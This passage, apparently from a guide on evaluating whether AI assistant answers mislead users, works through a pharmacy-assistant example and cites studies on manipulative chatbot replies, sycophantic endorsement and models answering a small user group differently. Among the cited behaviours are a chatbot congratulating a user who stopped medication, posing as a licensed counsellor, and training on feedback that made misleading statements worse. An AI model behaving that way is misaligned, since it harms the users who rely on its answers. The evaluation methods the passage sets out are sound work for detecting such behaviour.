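A random sample contains few members of a rare group. If the group makes up 2 per cent of customers, a random survey of 50 customers has about a 36 per cent chance (0.98⁵⁰) of including no members of the group. If it does include any, it will usually include only one or two. The evaluator would need 149 respondents to be 95 per cent sure of including at least one.

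Estimating the group's misled rate takes many more. For a margin of error of 10 percentage points at the usual 95 per cent confidence level, the evaluator needs about 96 members of the group:

1.96² × 0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 0.1² ≈ 96

The two 0.5s come from assuming that half the group is misled, the proportion that requires the largest sample. One customer in fifty is a member of the group, so a random sample would need about 4,800 customers to include 96 members on average. A sample of that size would include fewer than 96 about half the time, so the evaluator would need about 5,700 customers to be 95 per cent sure of getting enough.

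Measuring the net misled rate requires even more members, because some must read a control output. To estimate the difference between the two groups of readers to within 10 percentage points, the evaluator needs about 192 members in each group, or 384 in all. A random sample would need about 19,200 customers to contain that many members, which is more than most evaluators could recruit to test a single answer.

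The usual remedy is *oversampling*, recruiting more members of a group than its share of the population would provide. The pharmacy chain could invite 384 customers with a new prescription for a blood thinner, with their consent, and survey a few hundred other customers separately. It would then report a rate for each group. To report an overall rate as well, it would have to weight the answers so that the new patients counted for only 2 per cent of the total.

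If the chain has no prescription records to recruit from, it can ask many people a screening question and give the full survey only to those who qualify. Even a small error rate in the screening can greatly distort the result. Suppose the chain screens 4,800 people, and all 96 new patients answer correctly, but 1 per cent of the others wrongly say that they have just started a blood thinner, perhaps because they want the payment. Those 47 people would make up a third of the survey's respondents. If the AI's answer misled 60 per cent of the real patients and 1 per cent of the others surveyed, the measured rate would be about 41 per cent. Asking people to name their medicine would catch some of those who don't qualify.

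A system may answer a small group of users differently, as the models trained by Williams and colleagues did. The pharmacy chain should therefore collect the answers its assistant gives when a customer's questions suggest a new prescription, and show those answers to the new patients.

Oversampling works only for a group the evaluator has thought of and can recruit. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that about 0.07 per cent of ChatGPT's weekly users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. A random sample would need about 137,000 users to include 96 such users. Recruiting them through clinics would be more practical, but it would be wrong to show people in a mental-health crisis an answer that might worsen their delusions just to see whether they believe it. For such groups an evaluator may have to study existing conversations, even though it is harder to tell from these what people came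 to believe.

### Should the most credulous reader decide?

Almost every useful answer would fail a standard that required it to mislead nobody. Someone will misread "take one tablet a day with food" as permission to skip the tablet on a day without a proper meal. A developer who tried to prevent every such mistake would add so many warnings that users stopped reading them, or would have the assistant refuse to discuss medicines. People who needed the information would then go without it or get it from a less reliable source.

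Extra warnings can also create false beliefs. Suppose a longer version of the supplement answer lowers the misled rate among the 200 new patients from 60 to 40 per cent, so that 40 fewer of them think the combination is safe. But its alarming warnings lead another 5 per cent of the 9,800 other customers, or 490 people, to conclude wrongly that the supplement is dangerous for people who take no medicines. The longer answer may still be better, since missing out on a supplement is much less serious than bleeding. Judging only by the number of people misled would favour the shorter answer, so the evaluator also has to compare the consequences.

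The net misled rate answers part of the objection because it doesn't count people who would hold the false belief whatever they read. It does count people who misunderstand the tested answer in an eccentric way, so it is still useful to ask, as the FTC does, whether their reading is reasonable.

The objection is much weaker against reporting a separate rate for a group that the developer can foresee and that a mistake could seriously harm. New patients on blood thinners are such a group, and their reading of the answer is not foolish. Unlike an advertisement, the assistant can also ask customers whether they take other medicines before it answers. This takes most of them a few seconds, and the assistant can then warn only those who need it.

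## What experts establish: the facts and the reference answer

An evaluator who asks customers whether a supplement is safe with blood thinners needs to know the correct answer to score their replies. Domain experts have to supply this reference answer, because the assistant may have misled most of the customers in the same way, making the majority answer wrong.

### Building a reference answer

For the pharmacy assistant, the evaluator might recruit three pharmacists and ask each to write down the facts about the supplement before seeing what the assistant said, because otherwise they may start by defending or attacking its wording. Suppose they write that the supplement is safe for most healthy adults who take no medicines, that it can upset the stomach, that it can cause bleeding in people on blood thinners, and that people should stop taking it before an operation. Each fact has to be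 specific enough to score a survey question. "May interact with some medicines" would be too vague, because it doesn't identify which customers are at risk.

Facts also need dates, because a correct answer can become outdated. Full Fact, a British fact-checking organisation, put the same 22 questions to five chatbots every day for ten weeks from mid-July 2026. According to TRT Haber's *Beş yapay zeka sohbet botu doğruluk testine tabi tutuldu*, a Turkish news report, DeepSeek named Keir Starmer as Britain's prime minister on 15 September, an answer that had been correct until Andy Burnham took over in July. Gemini made a subtler mistake when asked how many migrants had arrived in small boats in the first half of the year. It subtracted July's arrivals from a total that ran to 1 August, so its figure of 12,210 included an extra day. An evaluator could catch that error only with a reference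 answer that stated the exact period.

The pharmacists then read the assistant's answer and list the conclusions a customer might draw from it, including careless ones. They mark each conclusion true or false and note any decision it could change.

| Conclusion a customer might draw | True or false | Decision it could change |
|---|---|---|
| It is safe for most healthy adults who take no medicines | True | Whether to buy it |
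| People on blood thinners can safely take it | False | Whether to take it with a blood thinner |
| There is no need to stop taking it before an operation | False | Whether to stop before surgery |
| It has no side effects at all | False | Probably none, since the stomach upset is mild |

The last conclusion is false but hardly matters. If the evaluator counted it with the others, customers at no real risk might make the misled rate look alarming.

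Each pharmacist should fill in the table alone. If they work together from the start, a junior pharmacist may defer to a senior one, and the evaluator won't learn that they disagreed. The evaluator then compares the tables. Some disagreements will be about what a term means. For example, one pharmacist may count aspirin as a blood thinner and another may not, and they can settle this by naming the medicines they mean. If they disagree about the evidence, they can show each other their sources or ask a specialist. The evaluator should keep the original tables so that anyone who later questions the reference answer can see where the pharmacists differed.

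Asking experts which of two answers is better is less useful. *Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs* (2024) reports a study in which ten dietitians and ten clinical psychologists compared pairs of AI answers to 25 prompts in their own field and explained their choices. The experts objected to factual errors, but they also preferred answers that were short, well organised or encouraging. These are sensible reasons to prefer an answer, but an evaluator can't tell from a preference which beliefs to score as false.

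### When experts disagree or make mistakes

Some disagreements among experts remain after discussion. The same researchers suggest that conflicting dietary advice and fast-changing guidelines may explain why an AI judge had trouble matching the dietitians. A panel of human experts could have the same difficulty.

Suppose a longer version of the answer about the supplement tells customers to stop taking the supplement "in good time" before an operation. Two of the pharmacists think this should mean two weeks, and the third thinks one week is enough. The evaluator shows the answer to 200 customers and asks when someone should stop. Eighty say two weeks before, 70 say one week, 10 say ten days and 40 say the day before. The survey also asks about blood thinners. Twenty-four customers wrongly believe that people on blood thinners can take the supplement, and all 24 are among the 40 who said "the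 day before".

The evaluator wants to report the share of customers who hold at least one false belief. That share depends on how the evaluator scores the contested question.

| Treatment of the question about operations | Customers with a false belief | Misled rate |
|---|---|---|
| Accept only the majority's answer, two weeks | 120 | 60% |
| Accept either pharmacist-approved answer, one week or two | 50 | 25% |
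| Accept anything from one week to two | 40 | 20% |
| Drop the question | 24 | 12% |

The customers' replies are the same in every row. Accepting only the majority's answer is hard to defend here, because it counts 70 customers as misled for agreeing with a qualified pharmacist. A list of acceptable answers works for separate alternatives, such as two suitable painkillers, but a range suits a length of time better, because a list containing one week and two weeks would mark ten days as wrong. Dropping the question hides 16 customers who understood the warning about blood thinners but would still stop the supplement only the day before surgery, which all three pharmacists consider too late. The evaluator should choose the scoring rule before seeing the replies, or it will be tempting to pick the rule that gives the most convenient rate.

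Experts can also agree and be wrong. Three pharmacists who work separately can still make the same error if they all learned it from the same textbook. In this survey, 24 customers thought the supplement was safe with blood thinners. If the other 176 thought it was unsafe and later research showed that the combination was harmless, the misled rate on that question would rise from 12 per cent to 88. An evaluator who has kept the individual replies can correct the rate without repeating the survey.

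### What journalists found in AI answers about news

Some evaluations rely on professional judgement alone. *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), published by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, is one of the largest. Between 24 May and 10 June 2025, 22 broadcasters in 18 countries put 30 questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. The organisers based the questions on what audiences had searched for, such as "Who is the Pope?" and "How did Trump calculate the tariffs?" Each prompt asked the assistant to use the broadcaster's own sources where possible.

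The organisers hid the assistants' names, and 271 journalists rated 2,709 answers for accuracy, sourcing, context, separation of opinion from fact, and editorialising (adding a viewpoint that was not in the cited source). The journalists judged each answer by the facts on the day the assistant produced it, and counted an inaccuracy as significant if it "could materially mislead the reader". They had shared criteria and worked examples, but apparently no common reference answer for each question.

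They found at least one significant problem in 45 per cent of the answers. This figure is a poor guide to how many answers could give readers a false belief about the news, because the most common problem was sourcing (31 per cent), which included answers with no direct link to a source, even if their facts were right. Significant inaccuracies appeared in 20 per cent of answers and significant gaps in context in 14 per cent. The choice of measure also affects how the assistants compare. Gemini had significant problems of some kind in 76 per cent of its answers, about twice the rate of any other assistant, but all four had significant inaccuracies in 18 to 22 per cent.

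The journalists were well placed to check answers against their sources. ChatGPT told the Flemish broadcaster VRT that climate change had intensified 25 of 219 extreme weather events analysed in 2024. According to the source, researchers had enough information to investigate only 29 of the 219, and climate change had intensified 25 of those. A reader could easily conclude that climate change had worsened about 11 per cent of the events studied, when the correct figure was about 86 per cent. The journalists' check shows this conclusion is false, but it does not show how many readers would reach it.

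Other errors might mislead hardly anyone. Copilot told the Dutch broadcaster NOS that Francis was the current Pope and, in the same answer, that he had died on 21 April. Many readers would have noticed the contradiction or already known about his death. Professional standards can also be stricter than a reader needs. The Spanish broadcaster RTVE objected when ChatGPT described a French politician as lacking "experience", because the source had suggested he lacked "preparation". Journalists should care about that difference, but it may not change what any reader thinks of him.

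The study's percentages are shares of answers, whereas a misled rate is a share of people. If 20 per cent of answers contained a significant inaccuracy, each answer had the same number of readers, and 30 per cent of those who read an inaccurate answer believed the error, then 6 per cent of all readers would be misled. The 20 per cent comes from the journalists' ratings, but the 30 per cent is hypothetical because nobody measured it. In separate BBC research, just over a third of British adults said they completely trusted AI to produce accurate summaries. That is a reason to worry that people will believe the errors, but it doesn't show what anyone believed after reading a particular answer.

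The share of answers with significant inaccuracies also varied between broadcasters, from 8 to 40 per cent. The EBU and BBC warn against using the study to compare countries or languages, and say that differences in how journalists applied the scale probably explain some of the variation. They don't describe having two journalists rate the same answer independently, so it is hard to tell whether a high share reflects stricter rating or worse answers in that language.

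The assistants have changed since then. The BBC had run a similar test in December 2024, and between the two rounds the share of answers in which it found significant problems fell from 51 to 37 per cent. The EBU (2025) said in its press release that it was looking for ways to continue the research on a rolling basis, but it appears not to have published another round. Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) reports on an EBU event in July 2026 and still gives the 2025 figures. Full Fact's more recent test found that the chatbots were usually right but sometimes gave outdated or miscalculated figures. It used different questions and methods, so it can't show whether the problems the journalists found have become rarer.

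### Questions without an agreed answer

The broadcasters' questions included "Is Viktor Orbán a dictator?" Apart from sourcing problems, the journalists found significant problems in 40 per cent of the answers to this question, compared with 9 per cent for a question about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup. An expert can look up the number of host countries, but two experts on Hungary who agree about every law Orbán's government passed might still disagree about whether to call him a dictator.

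Sayyed argues in his comment on the FTC's proposed policy on AI accuracy that accuracy is a meaningful benchmark for factual questions, but that nobody can find a single "best output" for a request for marriage advice, a persuasive essay or a judgement on a contested historical question. He would limit the FTC to things it can verify, such as whether a system followed a stated constraint or consulted the sources it named.

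Sayyed is writing about legal liability, but evaluators need a similar limit. If a customer asks the pharmacy assistant whether the supplement is "worth taking", the right answer depends partly on how much she minds the cost and the occasional stomach ache. Three pharmacists could vote on the answer, but a customer who disagreed with them would not be misled. The evaluator can still test the factual beliefs behind her decision, such as what the supplement does and whether it is safe with her other medicines.

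Who holds an opinion is also a question of fact. Copilot told Czech Radio that NATO membership provides the best security guarantees in modern history, presenting this as fact when it came from an interview with a politician. An evaluator would have trouble writing a reference answer on whether the claim is true. It would be much easier to ask readers whether the claim was an established fact or one politician's view, and score their answers.

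The reference answer can also include uncertainty. After the 2025 earthquake in Myanmar, several assistants repeated an early estimate by the United States Geological Survey that the death toll could exceed 10,000. RTVE's journalists pointed out that the estimate came from a forecasting model, which gave a 35 per cent probability that between 10,000 and 100,000 people had died. To test whether readers had understood the forecast, an evaluator could ask them what probability it gave for a death toll in that range. A reader who thought the agency had counted 10,000 deaths would be wrong, even if the final toll turned out to be that high.

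### Experts' interests and blind spots

The journalists worked for organisations with a stake in the results. Broadcasters lose readers when people get their news from an assistant, and their reputations can suffer when it misquotes them. The EBU and BBC used the study to call for more control over how AI companies use publishers' content, and Canada's public broadcaster was already suing OpenAI. Hiding the assistants' names would make it harder for journalists to favour one company, but they could still judge all four too harshly. However, each broadcaster's project team checked that every problem rated significant had clear evidence, and outsiders can check some of the judgements using the published examples.

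The pharmacy chain's pharmacists would also have conflicts of interest, because their employer sells the supplement and some of them may expect the assistant to replace them. The evaluator could add pharmacists who work elsewhere to the panel, and could publish the evidence behind each fact so that others can check it.

Experts who list the conclusions a reader might draw may also miss some. People who know a subject well may find it hard to imagine not knowing it, which psychologists call the *curse of knowledge*. If this affects pharmacists, they will leave out misunderstandings that never occur to them, and the survey won't ask about them. Neither the broadcasters' study nor the one with dietitians and psychologists tested this, because neither compared what experts expected lay readers to conclude with what those readers did conclude. The experts did think about readers. For example,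 one psychologist preferred a short answer because the reader might have obsessive-compulsive disorder and find too much information worrying, though nobody asked such readers whether this was right.

The evaluator can reduce the risk by adding customers' conclusions to the experts' list. Before the main survey, a few dozen customers could read the answer about the supplement and say in their own words who can take the supplement and who should avoid it. One might say that "healthy adults" means anyone under 65, and another that a product with no serious side effects is safe at double the dose. The pharmacists would then mark these conclusions true or false along with their own.

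## Asking people whether an output is misleading: experts, users and AI judges compared

With a reference answer, the evaluator knows which beliefs about the supplement are false, but not which of the assistant's thousands of answers cause them. The quickest way to find out is to ask raters which answers in a batch are misleading. Pharmacists, customers and other AI systems can all serve as raters, but they often disagree.

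### Why users can't report being misled

Asking users "Did this answer mislead you?" mainly identifies cases where they noticed the problem in time to avoid being misled. Users who were misled mostly won't have noticed, so they will say no.

This can make a harmful change look like an improvement. Suppose 100 customers on blood thinners read the supplement answer, and the developer then rewrites it in a warmer, more confident tone and shows it to another 100.

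| | Original answer | Rewritten answer |
|---|---|---|
| Customers left with the false belief | 40 | 55 |
| Customers with the false belief who say the answer misled them | 2 | 1 |
| Customers without the false belief who say the answer misled them | 15 | 5 |
| Share of all customers who say the answer misled them | 17% | 6% |

The misled rate rises from 40 to 55 per cent, while the share of customers who complain falls by almost two thirds.

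The complaints are still worth reading, because a customer who notices a missing warning has found a fault that may mislead others. The evaluator could also show customers the pharmacists' facts and ask them again. Some would then realise that the answer had misled them, but others might misremember what they had thought or be too embarrassed to admit they were misled.

Asking customers whether the answer would mislead other people doesn't help much, because a customer can't notice the missing warning unless she knows that the supplement can cause bleeding. If the evaluator tells her, she can spot the omission, but she is no longer reading the answer as an ordinary customer would.

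### What users notice

Users recognise some kinds of manipulation. For *The Siren Song of LLMs*, Shi, Xiao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 34 regular chatbot users aged 18 to 29 and showed each of them eleven pairs of replies. Both replies in a pair answered the same request, but only one contained a manipulative pattern. The interviewers asked whether either reply felt manipulative or deceptive, without saying which was which.

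Thirty-one of the 34 participants objected when a chatbot recommended particular products without being asked, and 29 objected when it posed as a licensed counsellor. Only 17 noticed excessive flattery, and 15 noticed a reply that hid the source of its material. Participants relied on obvious cues, such as a fake licence number, and tended to overlook behaviour they expected from a chatbot, such as agreeing with the user. In one scenario, a user said they had stopped taking their medication and the chatbot congratulated them, a reply that one participant called "heart-warming".

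The counts probably overstate how often people recognise manipulation in ordinary use. Customers at home have no neutral reply to compare with the one they get, and nobody prompts them to think about deception. The supplement answer also lacks the cues that participants relied on. It is polite, brief and true, but it misleads by omitting a warning.

Shi and colleagues found no clear link between participants' self-rated knowledge of AI and how many patterns they recognised, so recruiting raters who say they know a lot about AI may not help. Specific experience seemed more useful. For example, one participant who had caught ChatGPT giving false citations was quick to suspect the references in one of the scenarios.

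Users' ratings also depend on what they have heard about a system. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 162 people to one of six AI models. Before using it, participants read a page that described their model accurately or presented it as a better or worse model from the same company. Those who read the inflated description expected more intelligence from their model (5.46 out of 7) than those who read the unflattering one (4.79). A smaller gap remained after three tasks.

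The quality of participants' work depended on the model they actually used, not on how it was described. But work quality did not predict how their impressions of the model changed. Impressions improved when the model met participants' expectations and when they grew more confident about working with it. Participants reported all three themselves, so part of the relationship may reflect a general tendency to give high or low scores.

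Morabito and colleagues asked about usefulness and intelligence, not misleading content, so their results are only indirect evidence about it. Still, an evaluator who asks raters to compare two assistants should hide the assistants' names, or the ratings may partly reflect the vendors' advertising. But a study of what respondents believe should keep the pharmacy's logo above an answer if customers normally see it there, because the logo may be one reason they believe the answer.

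### How users' ratings compare with experts'

*What Users Cannot See* directly compares lay and expert raters. The researchers had GPT-5.6 reply to Reddit posts by people who were venting or asking for advice, and paid particular attention to what they call *endorsement*. A reply endorses when it agrees with the poster's view of why something happened or who behaved badly, or when it heightens the emotion. Endorsing a mistaken account could strengthen a false belief, but the study did not establish whether the posters' accounts were true, so an endorsing reply is not necessarily misleading.

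Two raters with clinical training coded 60 replies for endorsement and other behaviours. A panel of 94 American adults rated the same replies, with about three people per reply. When both experts marked a form of endorsement as present, the lay majority spotted it in only 18 of 30 cases (a sensitivity of 60 per cent), even though the questionnaire asked lay raters to look for these behaviours. When both experts marked it as absent, the lay majority agreed in 86 per cent of cases (the specificity).

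GPT-5.6 endorsed more when the researchers told it to reply as a close friend than as a therapist. Lay raters found the two versions about equally helpful, with average scores of 2.87 and 2.78 out of 4, so overall ratings would have hidden the problem.

The experts' judgements are an imperfect standard. Their agreement about endorsement, measured by weighted kappa, was only 0.40 (confidence interval 0.04 to 0.64), where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The comparison also left out cases on which the experts disagreed, and these were probably the hardest. Lay raters might have done worse on those cases, but their ratings can't be scored without an agreed answer.

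Experts and users may also judge different qualities. Prakash, Almansoori and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing LLM Response Quality in the Context of Technology-Facilitated Abuse*, studied advice for people whose partners use phones, online accounts or tracking devices to monitor or harass them. Two researchers checked 268 answers from four chatbots against authoritative sources, such as guidance from support organisations, and found 86 per cent inaccurate, incomplete or unsafe in some respect. Separately, 114 survivors of such abuse rated answers from the same chatbots on how confident they would feel about following the advice and how difficult it would be to follow.

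The survivors agreed poorly with one another. They also rated the answers that experts had called perfect about the same as the rest. This is weak evidence that users can't recognise good advice, because there were only 22 perfect answers and the survivors were not rating accuracy. More worryingly, survivors felt most confident about following advice from Aimee, a chatbot designed for people facing partner abuse, but the experts had judged 74 per cent of its answers unsafe, the highest share of the four chatbots. This comparison is rough because the two groups may not have seen the same answers.

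Even when both groups objected to the same advice, their reasons could differ. Several answers recommended radio-frequency detectors for finding hidden devices. The experts objected that these detectors are largely ineffective, while some survivors said they are expensive and hard to use. A survivor who could afford and use a detector might buy one, find nothing and wrongly conclude that nobody was tracking her.

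The survivors also knew things about their own lives that an expert would have to guess. They often feared that following the advice would provoke their partner. One said it would be hard to take out a separate phone plan while a spouse was paying the bills. The experts had criticised answers for ignoring this kind of risk in general, but a survivor can better judge whether it applies to her.

*Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues, 2026) examines what different raters think an answer should contain. The researchers recruited five dietitians, five mathematics teachers and ten people who had previously sought help with nutrition or mathematics. The participants and five AI models wrote criteria for judging AI answers, first after reading only the prompts and then after seeing three answers to each.

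The dietitians wrote criteria with specific limits, such as how much added sugar a recommended cereal could contain. Lay users cared more about clear language, useful layout and whether they could afford the food. The AI models' criteria mostly restated the prompt. On diet safety, the dietitians wrote an average of 1.2 criteria before seeing the answers and 2.0 afterwards, while the models' average fell from 1.2 to 0.2 and the lay users wrote none. When an answer recommended diets that one dietitian considered harmful, she added a criterion against them, but the AI models did not flag the problem.

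Seeing the answers also made the groups' criteria more alike. Some dietitians began to ask for bulleted lists after reading answers that used them. Szymanski and colleagues therefore recommend asking experts for detailed criteria before they see any output, and having them review outputs later if the budget allows. For the pharmacy assistant, this would stop a neatly organised answer from influencing what the pharmacists think a good answer should contain. Customers, who are well qualified to judge whether they find the answer clear, could then do so.

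### Correcting for raters' mistakes

Raters sometimes pass misleading outputs and sometimes flag sound ones. An evaluator who knows how often they make each mistake can work out what share of outputs they will flag:

flagged rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

The true rate here is the share of *outputs* that are misleading by the evaluator's chosen standard, whereas the misled rate is a share of people. The formula's first term covers the misleading outputs that raters catch, and the second covers the sound outputs that they flag by mistake.

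Suppose customers with a sensitivity of 0.5 and a specificity of 0.9 rate two assistants. One gives misleading answers 30 per cent of the time and the other 10 per cent. Their flagged rates are:

0.5 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.22

0.5 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.14

The customers flag 22 per cent of one assistant's answers and 14 per cent of the other's, so a real gap of 20 percentage points shrinks to 8. The measured gap equals the real gap multiplied by (sensitivity + specificity − 1), which is 0.4 here. If the multiplier were zero, raters would flag the same share of answers from both assistants, however much their real rates of misleading answers differed.

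In *What Users Cannot See*, the lay raters' multiplier for endorsement was 0.46. They were much better at recognising soothing behaviour, such as comforting the writer, with a sensitivity of 86 per cent. But they also saw it in many replies where the experts agreed it was absent, so their specificity was only 59 per cent and the multiplier was 0.45. A difference between two systems would therefore shrink by about the same amount for either behaviour, although sensitivity alone would suggest that the raters were far better at detecting soothing.

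The formula can be rearranged to estimate the true rate:

true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

For the assistant with a flagged rate of 22 per cent, this gives (0.22 + 0.9 − 1) ÷ 0.4 = 0.3, which is correct. Epidemiologists use the same method to estimate how common a disease is when a test for it makes mistakes.

The corrected rate is only as reliable as the figures used to calculate it. Suppose the lay raters flagged endorsement in 28 per cent of a new batch of cases. With a sensitivity of 60 per cent and a specificity of 86 per cent, the corrected rate is about 30 per cent. But the sensitivity estimate comes from only 30 cases, and its 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 42 to 75 per cent. Using those limits gives corrected rates of 50 and 23 per cent, before allowing for uncertainty about the specificity.

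The corrected rate is sometimes impossible. For example, it is −5 per cent if raters with an estimated sensitivity of 0.5 and specificity of 0.9 flag only 8 per cent of answers. Either one of the estimates is wrong for these answers or the raters happened to flag unusually few.

The correction can also make a comparison worse if one system's errors are harder to spot. Suppose Assistant A sometimes states the wrong dose, and raters catch 80 per cent of these errors. Assistant B leaves out warnings, and raters catch only 30 per cent of these omissions. The raters' specificity is 0.9 for both assistants.

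| | Assistant A | Assistant B |
|---|---|---|
| True rate | 20% | 30% |
| Flagged rate | 24% | 16% |
| Corrected rate, using one sensitivity for both (0.5) | 35% | 15% |
| Corrected rate, using a separate sensitivity for each | 20% | 30% |

Raters flag Assistant A more often, although Assistant B gives more misleading answers. If the evaluator estimates the raters' sensitivity from a mixture of both assistants' answers, the average is 0.5, and applying it to both assistants makes the wrong ranking look more decisive. The evaluator has to measure sensitivity separately for each assistant to recover the true rates.

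Training a model on users' ratings may reduce the share of its errors that raters catch, because the training discourages errors that users notice but not the ones they miss. This would fit the marketplace experiment by Liang and colleagues, in which true but misleading statements did more damage after training on human feedback. An evaluator should therefore measure raters' sensitivity again for each new version.

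All these figures also depend on who decided which answers were misleading. If the pharmacists overlook an omission, they will record the answer as sound, and customers who also overlook the omission will appear to have judged the answer correctly.

### Using AI judges

An *AI judge* is a language model that rates outputs according to written instructions. Its main advantages are speed and cost. Szymanski and colleagues cite a study by Hymel and colleagues in which language models worked about 720 times as fast as human experts, for a fraction of the cost. If the pharmacy assistant gives 50,000 answers a day and a pharmacist needs two minutes to check each one, checking them all would take the pharmacist nearly 1,700 hours, but an AI judge working 720 times as fast would need a little over two. The ratio will vary by task, but an AI judge can search every answer for rare failures that would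 probably not appear in the few hundred a pharmacist has time to read.

AI judges can also agree fairly well with experts. In *What Users Cannot See*, Qwen3.8-Max and Claude Sonnet 5 rated the replies using the same checklist as the clinically trained raters. On endorsement, their weighted kappa with the experts' average rating was 0.63 and 0.65 respectively, compared with 0.41 for the average of the lay raters.

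The judges' agreement was higher than the 0.40 between the two experts, but this doesn't mean the judges were better. Averaging two people's ratings smooths out some of their individual quirks, which makes the average easier to match. The researchers also used Qwen's own scores to select replies with a wide range of endorsement. Differences between such replies are easier to see, so agreement might be lower on an ordinary sample.

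Morabito and colleagues had GPT-5 score the quality of their participants' work. In a subset they checked, GPT-5's scores correlated with human ratings about as strongly as the human ratings correlated with each other.

Kanaan, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Belief*, found a much weaker match when they asked an AI judge to predict how readers would react. GPT-4o-mini estimated how credible an average reader would find AI-generated texts about health, elections and other public topics. Two people who had not seen its scores then rated how trustworthy an average reader would find 180 of the texts. The judge's scores had a correlation of only 0.22 with the people's average ratings, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The two people agreed with each other more, though still not closely, with a correlation of 0.44.

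The two people also compared pairs of texts and chose the more trustworthy one. They agreed on a winner in 46 pairs where the judge had accepted one text and rejected the other. In 29 of these pairs (63 per cent), they chose the text the judge had accepted, but this could be due to chance. Kanaan and colleagues concluded that the judge was useful for collecting texts on a large scale, but did not treat its scores as a measure of how deceptive the texts were.

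For the same topic and event, the judge accepted 90 per cent of texts written as third-person reports but only 45 per cent of those that told readers what to do. Medicine advice contains many instructions, such as when to take a tablet. A judge that rates instructions as less credible than customers do could miss the answers customers are most likely to act on.

Detecting endorsement and predicting trust are different tasks, which may explain why the AI judges did well in one study and poorly in the other. A judge can detect endorsement by comparing a reply with a definition, but predicting trust requires knowledge of how readers think. The models also differed in size and age, as GPT-4o-mini is a small model from 2024, while the judges that matched the clinical raters were much newer. The studies can't separate these explanations, so an evaluator who wants an AI judge to predict customers'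 misunderstandings should test it on that task.

AI judges may also overlook what an answer leaves out. The models that Szymanski and colleagues tested mostly based their criteria on what was already in the prompts and answers. Those models are now old, and the researchers gave them only simple instructions. Newer models may do better, but a judge may still have the same gaps in knowledge as the system it rates. The evaluator can reduce this risk by giving the judge the pharmacists' facts and their list of false conclusions. The judge then only has to check whether the answer includes a warning about blood thinners, without having to work out that one is needed.

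Having an AI judge read every answer doesn't remove the errors described by the formula. If the judge's sensitivity is 0.5, it misses about half of the misleading answers, whether it reads 500 or 50,000. More ratings make the flagged rate more precise, but no closer to the true rate.

The evaluator can instead use the judge to sort the answers and have pharmacists check a random sample of each group. Suppose the judge reads 10,000 answers and flags 900. The pharmacists check 300 of the flagged answers and find that 200 are misleading, which implies about 600 misleading answers in that group. They also check 300 of the 9,100 answers that the judge passed and find that 6 are misleading, which implies about 182 more. The estimated true rate is therefore 782 in 10,000, or 7.8 per cent.

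The pharmacists have checked the judge's work on the current answers, so this method doesn't rely on a sensitivity figure from an earlier test. Most of the remaining uncertainty comes from the 9,100 answers that the judge passed. Finding 6 misleading answers in a sample of 300 is consistent with a total of about 80 to 390 in that group, so any extra time the pharmacists have is best spent there.

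## Testing what users believe after they see the output

Pharmacists who check the assistant's answers can estimate how many are misleading, but not how many customers each one misleads. To find that out, the evaluator has to run a *belief test*, showing customers an answer and then asking them about the supplement. This takes longer than collecting ratings, but it measures the misled rate directly.

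### The steps of a belief test

The evaluator starts by recruiting respondents from the target population. For the supplement answer, these are the chain's customers, including those who buy for other people. Suppose 800 of them agree to take part.

A computer randomly assigns 400 of the 800 customers to read the supplement answer, in the format they would see in the assistant. The other 400 read a control output, such as the assistant's answer to a question about how to store the supplement. Random assignment makes the two groups alike on average. If customers could choose which answer to read, those who take several medicines might choose the one about side effects, and might already know more about interactions.

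Everyone then answers the same questions, including "Can someone who takes a blood thinner safely take this supplement?", which has the options "yes", "no" and "not sure". Without "not sure", customers with no opinion would have to guess, and some of their guesses would look like false beliefs. The evaluator should still report how many customers are unsure, because they may take the supplement anyway.

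The survey also includes questions about the dose and the price, and it doesn't mention deception, because that would put customers on their guard. *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (Nahar, Lee and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier experiments in which warnings helped people recognise false AI answers as less accurate. Customers at home get no such warning, so a survey that gave one would probably understate how many customers the answer misleads.

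The pharmacists' reference answer is "no", so the evaluator counts each "yes" as a false belief. Suppose 140 customers say "yes" after reading the supplement answer, and 80 say "yes" after reading the control output:

misled rate after the supplement answer = 140 ÷ 400 = 35%

misled rate after the control output = 80 ÷ 400 = 20%

net misled rate = 35% − 20% = 15 percentage points

With 400 people in each group, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference runs from about 9 to 21 percentage points. A journalist who reported that the assistant had misled 35 per cent of customers would be blaming it for a belief that about 20 per cent would hold anyway. But the chain should still care about the 35 per cent, because a customer who takes the supplement with a blood thinner may bleed no matter what led her to think it was safe.

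Before anyone leaves, the evaluator tells both groups that the supplement can cause bleeding in people on blood thinners. Otherwise the test could put some of them in danger.

### Choosing the control output

The net misled rate depends on what the control group reads. If the group reads the storage answer, its responses show what customers believe when the assistant tells them nothing about safety. The evaluator could instead use the supplement answer with a warning about blood thinners added. That warning would correct some customers who already held the false belief, so the control group's misled rate might fall to 8 per cent, making the difference between the groups 27 points.

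The 15-point difference measures how much the answer adds to the false beliefs customers already have. The 27-point difference measures how many more customers would avoid the false belief if the assistant included the warning, which a developer needs to know when deciding whether to add it. The control label in the *Merck* vitamin case was more like the version with the warning, because it showed pharmacists what the product really contained. An evaluator who reports a net misled rate should therefore print the control output beside it.

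A poorly chosen control can distort the result. If the storage answer ended with "Ask a pharmacist about your other medicines", that line would make some customers think about interactions, so fewer would say "yes" and the supplement answer would look more misleading by comparison. The control should also match the tested answer in length, tone and layout, so that customers read both with about the same care.

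### Asking about beliefs beforehand

The evaluator can also ask customers what they believe before they read anything, which can reveal changes that cancel out in the net misled rate. If 80 of the 400 customers held the false belief before reading the supplement answer and 140 held it afterwards, the answer may have misled 60 people and corrected nobody, or it may have misled 80 and corrected 20. The net rate is the same in both cases, but the answer harmed more people in the second.

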